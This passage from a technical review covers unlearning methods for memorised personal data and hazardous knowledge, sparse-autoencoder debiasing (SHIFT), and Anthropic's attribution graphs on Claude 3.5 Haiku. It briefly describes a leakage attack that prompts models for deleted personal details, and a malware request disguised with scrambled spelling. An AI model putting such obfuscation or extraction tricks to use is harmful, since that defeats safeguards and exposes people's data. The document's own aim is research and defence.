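SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, can change any weight. The strength of its push is roughly 2c/(1 + c), where c is p^10 in these experiments and p is the model's average probability per word of the unwanted answer. The strength is 0.52 when p is 0.9 but only 0.002 when p is 0.5, so the method nearly stops pushing once the model has become unsure. The other two methods are MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which is based on ROME and designed to leave other facts unchanged.

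The results for email addresses in the 1-billion-weight model were:

| Method | Forget set: answer still correct (%) | Retain set: answer still correct (%) | Change in general knowledge score | Localisation AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |

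The percentages are the share of tokens that were correct, and the general knowledge score is accuracy on the MMLU exam questions. SimNPO removed most of the email addresses, but it changed the weights that stored them barely more than the other weights. In the 7-billion-weight model, it also lowered the MMLU score by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 points for the oracle.

To test whether the details were gone, Boglioni and colleagues trained each model further on other people's personal details, which it had also memorised, and then prompted it 200 times about each person in the forget set. For email addresses, the oracle's models leaked details of the fewest people, followed by SimNPO's. AlphaEdit's and MemFlex's models leaked large parts of the forget set.

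The oracle did not have an advantage for every kind of detail. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle, with an AUC of about 0.515. SimNPO also suppressed phone numbers better in the smaller model, leaving 1.7% of the tokens correct, compared with 6.3% for the oracle. A method can therefore delete some details about as durably as the oracle even when its changes are hardly concentrated in the weights that store them.

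### Why being told the location helped

The oracle's AUC is high because its design prevents it from changing any weight outside the target. The informative result is that it leaked less, and several features of the experiment could have contributed to that.

The oracle differs from the other methods in its training objective as well as in which weights it changes. None of the other methods applies the oracle's objective to a random 15% of the weights, the comparison Lee and colleagues made. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from changing the right weights and how much comes from the objective or from changing fewer weights.

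The details to keep are also in separate weights from the details to delete, so the oracle can disrupt its target without overwriting them. In Lee and colleagues' models, all the weights were trained on the retain set before some of them learned the forget set, so those weights were no safer to change than random ones. This probably explains part of the difference between the two results. An ordinary model is more like Lee and colleagues' in this respect, because normal training doesn't keep one person's details apart from another's.

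The low scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex also need careful interpretation. Boglioni and colleagues chose the target weights individually at random, so nearly every layer and neuron contains about the same share of them. A method therefore can't score much above 0.5 by selecting whole layers or modules. The researchers also checked whether these methods favoured the right weights within the modules they edited, and found no improvement. But the testbed can't be used to assess Guo and colleagues' claim about lookup layers, because none of its layers holds more of the details than others. AlphaEdit's score doesn't test causal tracing either, because Boglioni and colleagues took its layers (4 to 8) from earlier work instead of running the tracing step on their own models.

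Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not confine memories in this way. They suggest that developers who have to train on sensitive data could confine it to particular weights from the start. The oracle's results support this approach more directly than they support searching for the weights afterwards, because a developer who had confined the data would also have a list of the weights that hold it.

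### The best place to delete a fact

Even a correct location may be the wrong place to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) stored invented facts either in Qwen2.5-7B's own weights or in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Their locator separated the two kinds of fact almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981. They then ran the unlearning method NPO on each of 36 facts in both places, scoring each result as forgetting minus damage to other knowledge. The adapter was the better place for 35 of the 36 facts, but only 17 facts were stored in the place where NPO scored better.

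If half the facts were in each place, as the paired design suggests, these two numbers imply that the adapter was the better place to intervene for all 18 facts stored in the model's own weights, and that the single exception was a fact stored in the adapter. The locator's answer was accurate but did not help in choosing where to intervene. This may be specific to adapters, which could simply suit this kind of training, but here the best place to intervene was clearly not always where the fact was stored.

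Qian and colleagues therefore score a group of weights by what the planned update would do:

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the forgetting expected from a small step on this group, R is the expected damage to retained knowledge, P is the expected damage to other protected behaviour, and N is the effect on unrelated text. All four are first-order estimates. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose group A has F = 5 and R = 4, group B has F = 3 and R = 0.5, and both have P = 0 and N = 1. Ignoring ε, A scores 1 and B scores 2.5, although A is more strongly linked to what the model should forget.

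The best weights also depend on the unlearning method. When Qian and colleagues chose equally large sets of weights for NPO and SimNPO, the two sets shared about a quarter of their members (a Jaccard overlap of 0.143).

### Which gains come from choosing the weights

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, use a circuit to choose where to delete hazardous knowledge. They score the connections in Llama-3.1-8B with EAP-IG on 50 questions about biological hazards, and allow changes only in the ten MLP layers with the highest totals. They also want the deletion to survive compression. Developers often round a model's weights to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values and erases changes much smaller than the gap between values. They estimate that spreading an update over all 8 billion weights makes each change hundreds of times too small to survive, so they enlarge every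 small change to the width of the narrowest gap.

Their experiments include a random set of weights of the same size. On these four-choice questions, guessing gives about 25%.

| Weights changed | Accuracy on hazardous questions (%) | Accuracy on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 60.3 |
| Chosen by circuit attribution | 43.0 | 57.3 |
| Chosen at random | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| Lowest attribution scores | 55.1 | 45.1 |
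| Chosen by circuit attribution, without enlarging small changes | 51.3 | 47.1 |

Attribution helped in this comparison, especially in protecting general knowledge, although the control was a single random selection of weights. The attributed weights without the enlargement step did no better than the random weights with it.

Sadhu and colleagues also claim that their method dismantles the circuit. As evidence, they rerun EAP-IG after unlearning and score how much the circuit's attributions have changed. But they chose the circuit with EAP-IG too, so this test has the circularity that LACUNA was built to avoid. They acknowledge that general damage to the model can also produce a large change. SimNPO, for example, scored higher than their method (1.43 against 1.14) after reducing the model's MMLU accuracy to 29.5%, close to guessing.

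Choosing whole layers takes less computation. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) handle deletion requests that arrive one after another. For each request, they set each layer's weights to zero in turn, measure how much the model's error on the text changes, and update only the 25% of layers with the largest changes. After 300 requests to Llama-3-8B, the full method scored 0.73 for forgetting and 0.71 for retention, where 1 means matching a model that never trained on the deleted texts. Without layer selection, the scores were 0.40 and 0.48.

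This comparison shows that restricting the updates helped, but restricting them to a random 25% of the layers might have helped as much. The layer score also isn't compared with scores on other text, so a layer that the model uses for all text will rank highly for any request. A large gradient can be similarly misleading. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found that the last layers had large gradients, but that unlearning worked poorly when updates were restricted to the last two.

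Qian and colleagues compared their score with a random selection of equal size, on data derived from TOFU. Combined with a step that can revise the selection partway through training, the score beat random selection by 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO. It beat WAGLE by much more, 0.136 and 0.298. Random selection also beat seven of the nine other methods, including WAGLE and MemFlex, which Lee and colleagues had also found to be no better than random selection.

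## Removing gender from a profession classifier by listing its features

Unlearning methods choose weights by their scores, without anyone having to know what the weights do. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), in which a person decides which internal features to remove. The researchers trained a classifier that relied on gender to tell professors from nurses, and listed the 67 features that contributed most to its answers. They judged that 55 of these had nothing to do with the job and removed them, which raised accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%.

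### Splitting an activation into features

Single neurons are hard to describe, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations at one place in a model as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Marks and colleagues used this form:

f = ReLU(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f + b_D

The first line is the encoder, which computes a strength for every feature from the activation x. ReLU turns negative strengths into zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction (a column of W_D with length 1) by its strength and adds up the results. The two b terms are learned constants. In Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, each activation has 512 numbers. Each of the model's SAEs has 64 times as many features, or 32,768.

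Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖ + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total strength of the features. Suppose x is (3, 4.1), λ is 0.1, the constants are zero, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using the first two at strengths of 3 and 4.1 reproduces x exactly and gives a loss of 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71. Using only the third at a strength of 5 gives (3, 4), which misses x by 0.1, so the loss is 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.6. The single feature has the lower loss, although its reconstruction is less accurate.

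Real SAEs leave errors too. In Pythia-70M, the features explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the activations, depending on the place. An edit that swapped x for the edited reconstruction would therefore delete the error along with the chosen feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that avoids this. To ablate feature i, which has direction vᵢ, it subtracts only that feature's part:

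x′ = x − fᵢvᵢ

Marks and colleagues also keep the errors in the model, and score them alongside the features.

The features have no labels after training. To describe one, a person looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. One feature in Pythia-70M was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née". Another was active on "RN" and "nurse". Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such a description as a hypothesis to test on new texts, including near misses.

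### Male professors and female nurses

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so either gender or profession alone could predict every label. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear model on Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over all the words of a biography.

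SHIFT then had four steps:

1. Score the features with integrated gradients, using a baseline of zero and the classifier's error as the output, and keep those above a threshold. This left 67.
2. Read each feature's examples and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. Marks and colleagues marked 55 as irrelevant.
3. Set those 55 to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same male professors and female nurses, with the features still removed.

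None of these steps uses the balanced set. Marks and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and removed 43 of 46 features. The table shows percentage accuracy on the balanced set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, with "professor" counting as male, so a classifier that used only profession would score 50%. The worst group is whichever of the four has the lowest profession accuracy.

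| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
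| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The first row implies that the unrepaired Pythia classifier was right for roughly 99% of male professors and female nurses, but for only about 25% of female professors and male nurses.

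In Pythia, removing the features produced most of the improvement. In Gemma, removing them also made the classifier less accurate on professions, and retraining restored that accuracy. Retraining also tested the removal, because gender still predicted every training label and the classifier could have relearned to use it if it were still easy to read from the edited model. The classifier's accuracy at predicting gender stayed close to 50%.

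Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Instead, they used the balanced set, which SHIFT doesn't have, to find and remove the neurons with the largest effect on gender accuracy. This still did much worse than SHIFT with features, because the neurons that mattered most for gender also helped with profession.

The concept bottleneck, a stronger baseline, describes each biography by its similarity to 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and classifies it from those similarities alone. In Gemma, it beat SHIFT when SHIFT was used without retraining. Someone must list the relevant concepts in advance, rather than recognise the irrelevant ones as SHIFT requires.

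### Why a person could use the list

The 16 SAEs that Marks and colleagues used for Pythia have more than half a million features in total, and attribution narrowed these to 67. The listed features were also unusually easy to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 100, volunteers gave an average rating of 81.5 to the top features for this task, 52.8 to random features and 36.0 to the top neurons. The volunteers were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and a broader group would probably have disagreed more.

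The developer also only had to decide whether to keep or remove each feature, and removing one was easy. With the heat maps of horses, by contrast, the developer had to guess what a bright corner meant and then devise a repair.

It is less clear how much the person's judgement added. Removing random features had no effect, but the researchers drew these from all the features, and only a small share of those are active on any given word. The comparison therefore supports the attribution step more than the person's reading of the features. The features chosen with gender labels came from the same list of 67, and any two sets of 55 from that list share at least 43 members, so the two methods were bound to give similar results. The person's choice gave better worst-group accuracy in Pythia, 76.0% against 62.9%, but worse in Gemma. Removing a random 55 of the 67 would test the person's judgement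 more directly.

SHIFT can remove either cue, so it also depends on the person reading the features to know which one is illegitimate. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained their own classifiers on male professors and female nurses. With Gemma-2-2B, the classifier relied mostly on profession, and which cue it learned depended partly on training settings such as the batch size. To get a large effect, they had to remove profession, which raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and cut profession accuracy from 86% to 65%.

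The feature descriptions also have to be accurate. Marks and colleagues noticed that volunteers tended to describe a feature by its topic and overlook grammar. A feature described as "nursing" that also responded to "she" would stay in the model and preserve some of the gender cue.

Finally, the features have to cover the behaviour, and nobody can read the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Even a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another problem, absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for female words might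 not activate on "mother" because a separate "mother" feature carries that information. Someone who removed only the general feature would leave the "mother" feature in place.

### Deleting "she" and "his" works too

Much of the gender information in these biographies is in a few kinds of words, such as pronouns and titles. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* tested how far this explains the result for Pythia. Of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed, 10 came from the embeddings, where the model has not yet processed any context.

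| Change | Profession accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all 55 features | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Remove only the 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Remove only the other 45 | 84 | 58.5 |
| Delete gendered words and train on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |

The method in the last row needs no SAE. Deleting the words gave only 86.5% with the classifier on layer 4, as in the original experiment. But a classifier trained directly on a different model's word embeddings reached 92.7%, so the task hardly needs a language model.

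The post criticises the dataset. A method that found only features for particular words would have passed this test, so the result doesn't show whether SHIFT could remove a cue that the model has to compute from context. The post suggests harder cases that couldn't be solved by finding and deleting words, such as detecting deception or stopping a reward model (which scores answers during training) from favouring flattery.

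Deleting gendered words requires someone to suspect gender first. A developer who didn't could have learned that the classifier used gender from the list of 67 features, many of which detected gendered pronouns and names. This is an advantage of the list, but the experiment didn't test it, because Marks and colleagues had planted the flaw themselves. A proper test would not tell the people reading the list what the cue was, as Adebayo and colleagues did with heat maps.

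### SHIFT as a benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a score for comparing SAEs:

score = (A_removed − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

Without retraining, SHIFT raises the biased Pythia classifier's accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% by removing features. A classifier trained directly on the intended concept reaches 93.0%, so SHIFT closes (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, of the gap between the biased classifier and this one.

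They replaced the reader with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its labels agreed moderately well with their own, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). SAEs that scored well with this filter also tended to score well without it (r = 0.81). A newer SAE design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, reached 90% on Pythia with one SAE, compared with 88% for the original 16 SAEs.

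They also found that an untrained SAE with random weights did fairly well on a related test when no judge checked the features. About 9,000 of its features were active at once, more than the 2,304 numbers in the activation. Successful removal is therefore weak evidence that the features are meaningful unless the SAE is sparse.

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, adopted the score under the name "spurious correlation removal". *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reused the biographies to test SAEs specialised for rare concepts, and chose features by their effect on gender accuracy instead of by human judgement. Choosing features with gender labels tests whether an SAE separates two known concepts, but not whether a reader would notice a cue that nobody had labelled.

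Other researchers also use features but select them differently. On the same biographies, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a sparse linear model to the features and matched or slightly beat SHIFT, both with and without retraining. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed features chosen by attribution from a full language model, Gemma-2-9B. This reduced the model's race and gender stereotypes about professions without harming its ability to recognise the demographics of names. For bias about education, removing features chosen by correlation worked better.

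### SAEs against simpler tools

SAEs have done worse where a simple method can do the same job. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained probes on many datasets, using either SAE features or the activations themselves. With plentiful, balanced data, adding the SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered performance. The paper also reports that simple baselines without SAEs gave similar results in finding spurious correlations, the purpose of SHIFT, where SAEs had at first looked promising.

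At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. Linear probes did better and took little compute, and the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues includes a similar result for steering. In a test of steering a Llama model to answer in a chosen language, directions computed straight from the activations scored 84.5 and SAE directions scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers.

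One reply is that these results concern current SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up to the probing study, accepts that some future form might be useful, but distinguishes that hope from the belief that today's SAEs are great. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe when the target is known, but see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want to discover something or use the same features to answer many questions.

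SHIFT fits that defence fairly well, because training a probe for gender requires someone to already suspect that the classifier uses gender and to have labels for it. But an SAE isn't the only way to produce a readable list of what the classifier might be relying on.

### Shortcuts as statements about the text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, list a classifier's shortcuts as true-or-false statements about its input. Their main test used a dataset of sentence pairs, where the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One statement might be that the second sentence contains a negation. UNMASK works in stages:

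1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any input.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns associated with a label, and a separate part of the data has to confirm each association.
3. A screening test looks at examples that have the pattern but a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier still tends to give the associated label.
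4. One language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The average fall in the probability of the associated label measures the classifier's reliance on the pattern.

For example, if a rewrite that removes the negation lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 80% to 65%, the effect is 15 percentage points. This is an ablation of the text, with the rewritten example as the baseline. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct answer.

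The fourth stage tests which patterns in the data the model uses. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a more extensively trained model of the same kind, on six. Sentence pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had ten times the odds of being a contradiction, but neither model relied on this pattern. For film reviews, UNMASK found many words that predicted a positive or negative label but no shortcuts. We would expect this, because a rewrite that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the criticism some other way.

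To repair the model, Ravuru and Srivastava use UNMASK's statements to sort training examples into groups, take equal numbers from each, and retrain. On a set of online comments that mention groups such as religions, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy at detecting toxic comments from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand. When Ravuru and Srivastava mined single words instead of statements and applied the same statistical tests, the repair reached 68.2%. With another repair method, however, single words did better than statements, at 69.3% compared with 66.0%.

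Anyone can check one of these statements by running its code, whereas a feature's description is an interpretation of examples. UNMASK also needs no access to the model's activations. But it can find only shortcuts that a line of code can express, which rules out those based on a topic or a writing style. Its rewrites often remove several patterns together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each pattern's own effect. It also missed some simple cues, including two of the eight labelled identities in the online comments, "male" and "female".

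UNMASK's screening and repair would be hard to apply to the biographies, because both need examples where the cue and the label disagree. Marks and colleagues' training set had no female professors or male nurses, so there would be almost nothing to balance. SHIFT doesn't need such examples. Changing "she" to "he" throughout a nurse's biography could still reveal the classifier's reliance on gender, and deleting the gendered words would then be enough to repair it.

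## Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

SHIFT's list of features shows how much each feature contributed to a classifier's answer, but not how the features affected one another. An attribution graph shows both for a single response. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the method, mainly on 18L, an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

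The graph runs from the words of the prompt, through features, to the possible next words. The number on each connection shows how much one node added to the next.

### Transcoders in place of MLPs

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one place in a model as a combination of features, so it doesn't show how an MLP turns one set of features into another. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, using features that are mostly inactive. A researcher can therefore replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how one feature affects another through it.

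Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the model's running total at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ (summed over layers k up to l)

Here xˡ is the running total at layer l, aˡ is the strength of each feature that reads from that layer, and ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets strengths below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions at all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

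The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised error is 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the largest 18L transcoder.

Letting a feature write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter one can't show. If the model works that way, the shorter graph is easier to read but less faithful.

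### Building the graph for one prompt

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention weights, along with the factors it uses to rescale its activations. Treat both as constants.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features.
3. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the predicted one.
4. Compute the connections between the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens.
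5. Remove the nodes and connections that matter least to the output.
6. Group features that play similar roles.

After step 3, the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the original because the error terms make up any difference, however large. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

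With attention and rescaling held constant, the input to each feature is a sum over earlier nodes. The connection from feature s to feature t is

Aₛ→ₜ = aₛ × wₛ→ₜ

where aₛ is the strength of s, and wₛ→ₜ is the amount that each unit of s adds to t's input. The weight covers every layer that s writes to and every attention head that carries its output towards t.

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature that promotes capitals, and 0.8 from error terms. Its total input is 4, so the graph predicts that ablating the Texas feature would halve that input.

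For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every connection and scale each node's incoming connections to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the example, the Texas feature supplies 0.5 of the Austin feature's input. If a Dallas feature supplies 0.6 of the Texas feature's input, the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 of the connections.

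Most of the compute goes into training the transcoder, before anyone draws a graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 GPU-hours. In May 2025, Anthropic released software for drawing these graphs for open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve that state's capital.

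Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" in the graph. In the two-step route, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capitals groups both activate features that promote "Austin".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and Austin groups but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and Haiku named other state capitals instead of Austin. When the group that promotes capitals was suppressed, Haiku answered with something other than a capital.

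They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This swap alone would be weaker evidence, because an injected feature could outweigh the model's usual route to "Austin", as edits to facts can. The suppression tests make that less likely, because they disturbed the existing route and changed the features that the graph predicted would change.

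But the suppression was stronger than an ablation. The researchers usually set features to a negative multiple of their original strength, because setting them to zero often changed the answer too little. In the numerical example above, changing the Texas feature from 4 to −4 would remove all of the Austin feature's input, even though Texas supplies only half of it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they need this extra suppression because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

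### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because the researchers can compare a feature's activity with the right answer on every two-digit problem. For "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has several parallel routes. One combines the final digits, 6 and 9, into a feature for sums that end in 5. The others estimate the sum at different levels of precision, and one of these has a feature for sums of about 92. Combining the final digit with the estimates gives 95.

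The route for final digits needs an intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from two numbers. Its combined input for 1+4 and 2+3 equals its combined input for 1+3 and 2+4. If it is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which sums to 5. Haiku therefore has features that act like small lookup tables, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which feed the features for sums.

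When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The answer kept its estimated size, but its last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for the final 9 should likewise give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly separated the two kinds of route but did not fully predict the answer.

### How closely the graph matches the model

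Most faithfulness measurements come from 18L. Without error terms or frozen attention, the replacement model's top prediction matched 18L's on about 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers chose prompts that 18L completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy completions did not inflate the figure.

With the error terms restored, the question is how much of the graph runs through them. Nobody can interpret an error term or trace it further back. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores:

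- Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features and words rather than error terms.
- Replacement measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt's words.

Replacement is stricter because gaps compound along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from known nodes, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence is traceable after two steps. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was similar, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37.

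Some graphs are far worse, such as the one for a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused the request, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

To test the connections, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the changes in later features. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. During an intervention, however, they hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer and keep the original attention weights, which nearly guarantees that direct connections behave as predicted. Effects that pass through several features and effects on the model's answer are therefore more informative.

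They also made the same small changes to 18L and its substitute. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over later layers, and the effects differed more in size than in direction. A developer could therefore trust a graph more for choosing which feature to change than for deciding how much to change it.

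These tests also cover more of the graph than the published diagrams usually show. The diagrams leave out necessary but dull features, such as one that recognises a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not test whether the diagrams alone could produce the behaviour, though researchers did run that kind of test on the name circuit in GPT-2 small.

### What frozen attention leaves out

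Because the graph takes attention weights as given, it can't explain how the model set them. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after the first "Aunt".

Suppose an attention head gives the earlier "Sally" a weight of 0.9, and a weight of 1 would add 5 to the answer's logit. The connection's strength is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If changing the first "Aunt" to "Uncle" lowered the weight to 0.1, the real contribution would fall to 0.5, but the graph would still predict 4.5.

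The gap matters more when the whole task is to choose the right word. Given three possible years for the end of the Second World War, Haiku chose "(B) 1945". The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers searched by hand and found three features that respond to correct options and affected the answer, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

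Attribution graphs also omit inactive features, which can be needed to explain a behaviour. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar people suppress. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that the "can't answer" features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing Jordan with an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

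Such gaps are one reason Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish explaining an attribution graph from explaining a computational graph. An attribution graph gives the amounts that passed between parts of the model on one input. The full computation also includes the operations that produced those amounts and would produce different ones on another input. They argue that a transcoder makes the full computation harder to recover, because it has a different mathematical form from the layers it imitates. The transcoder's features don't directly show which weights to edit, or what the model will do on unfamiliar data.

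Their alternative, parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of the simple pieces described earlier:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction in its input (V_c) and writes one direction in its output (U_c). The method also splits the matrices that compute queries and keys, so it can describe how attention selects words. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model, for example, a query piece that is active on some forms of "to be" works with a key piece to detect "it" before the verb. They also draw attribution graphs between the pieces, but these graphs still describe particular inputs.

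### Telling similar features apart

A graph has to be readable as well as faithful, and even after pruning it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from these successes.

One difficulty is labelling features accurately. When Ameisen and colleagues relied only on examples of text, they thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was one that detects sums ending in 5. Features can also be narrower than their labels. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They therefore group related features by hand, which is slow and loses information.

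Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a related problem. When researchers asked a model the colour of grass, two features that both seemed to mean "green" were active. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The first fed features for naming colours, and the second fed features for writing colours as computer codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

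Raw connection weights are a poor way to find these downstream features, because two features can have a large weight between them and never be active together. The researchers therefore used a measure called TWERA:

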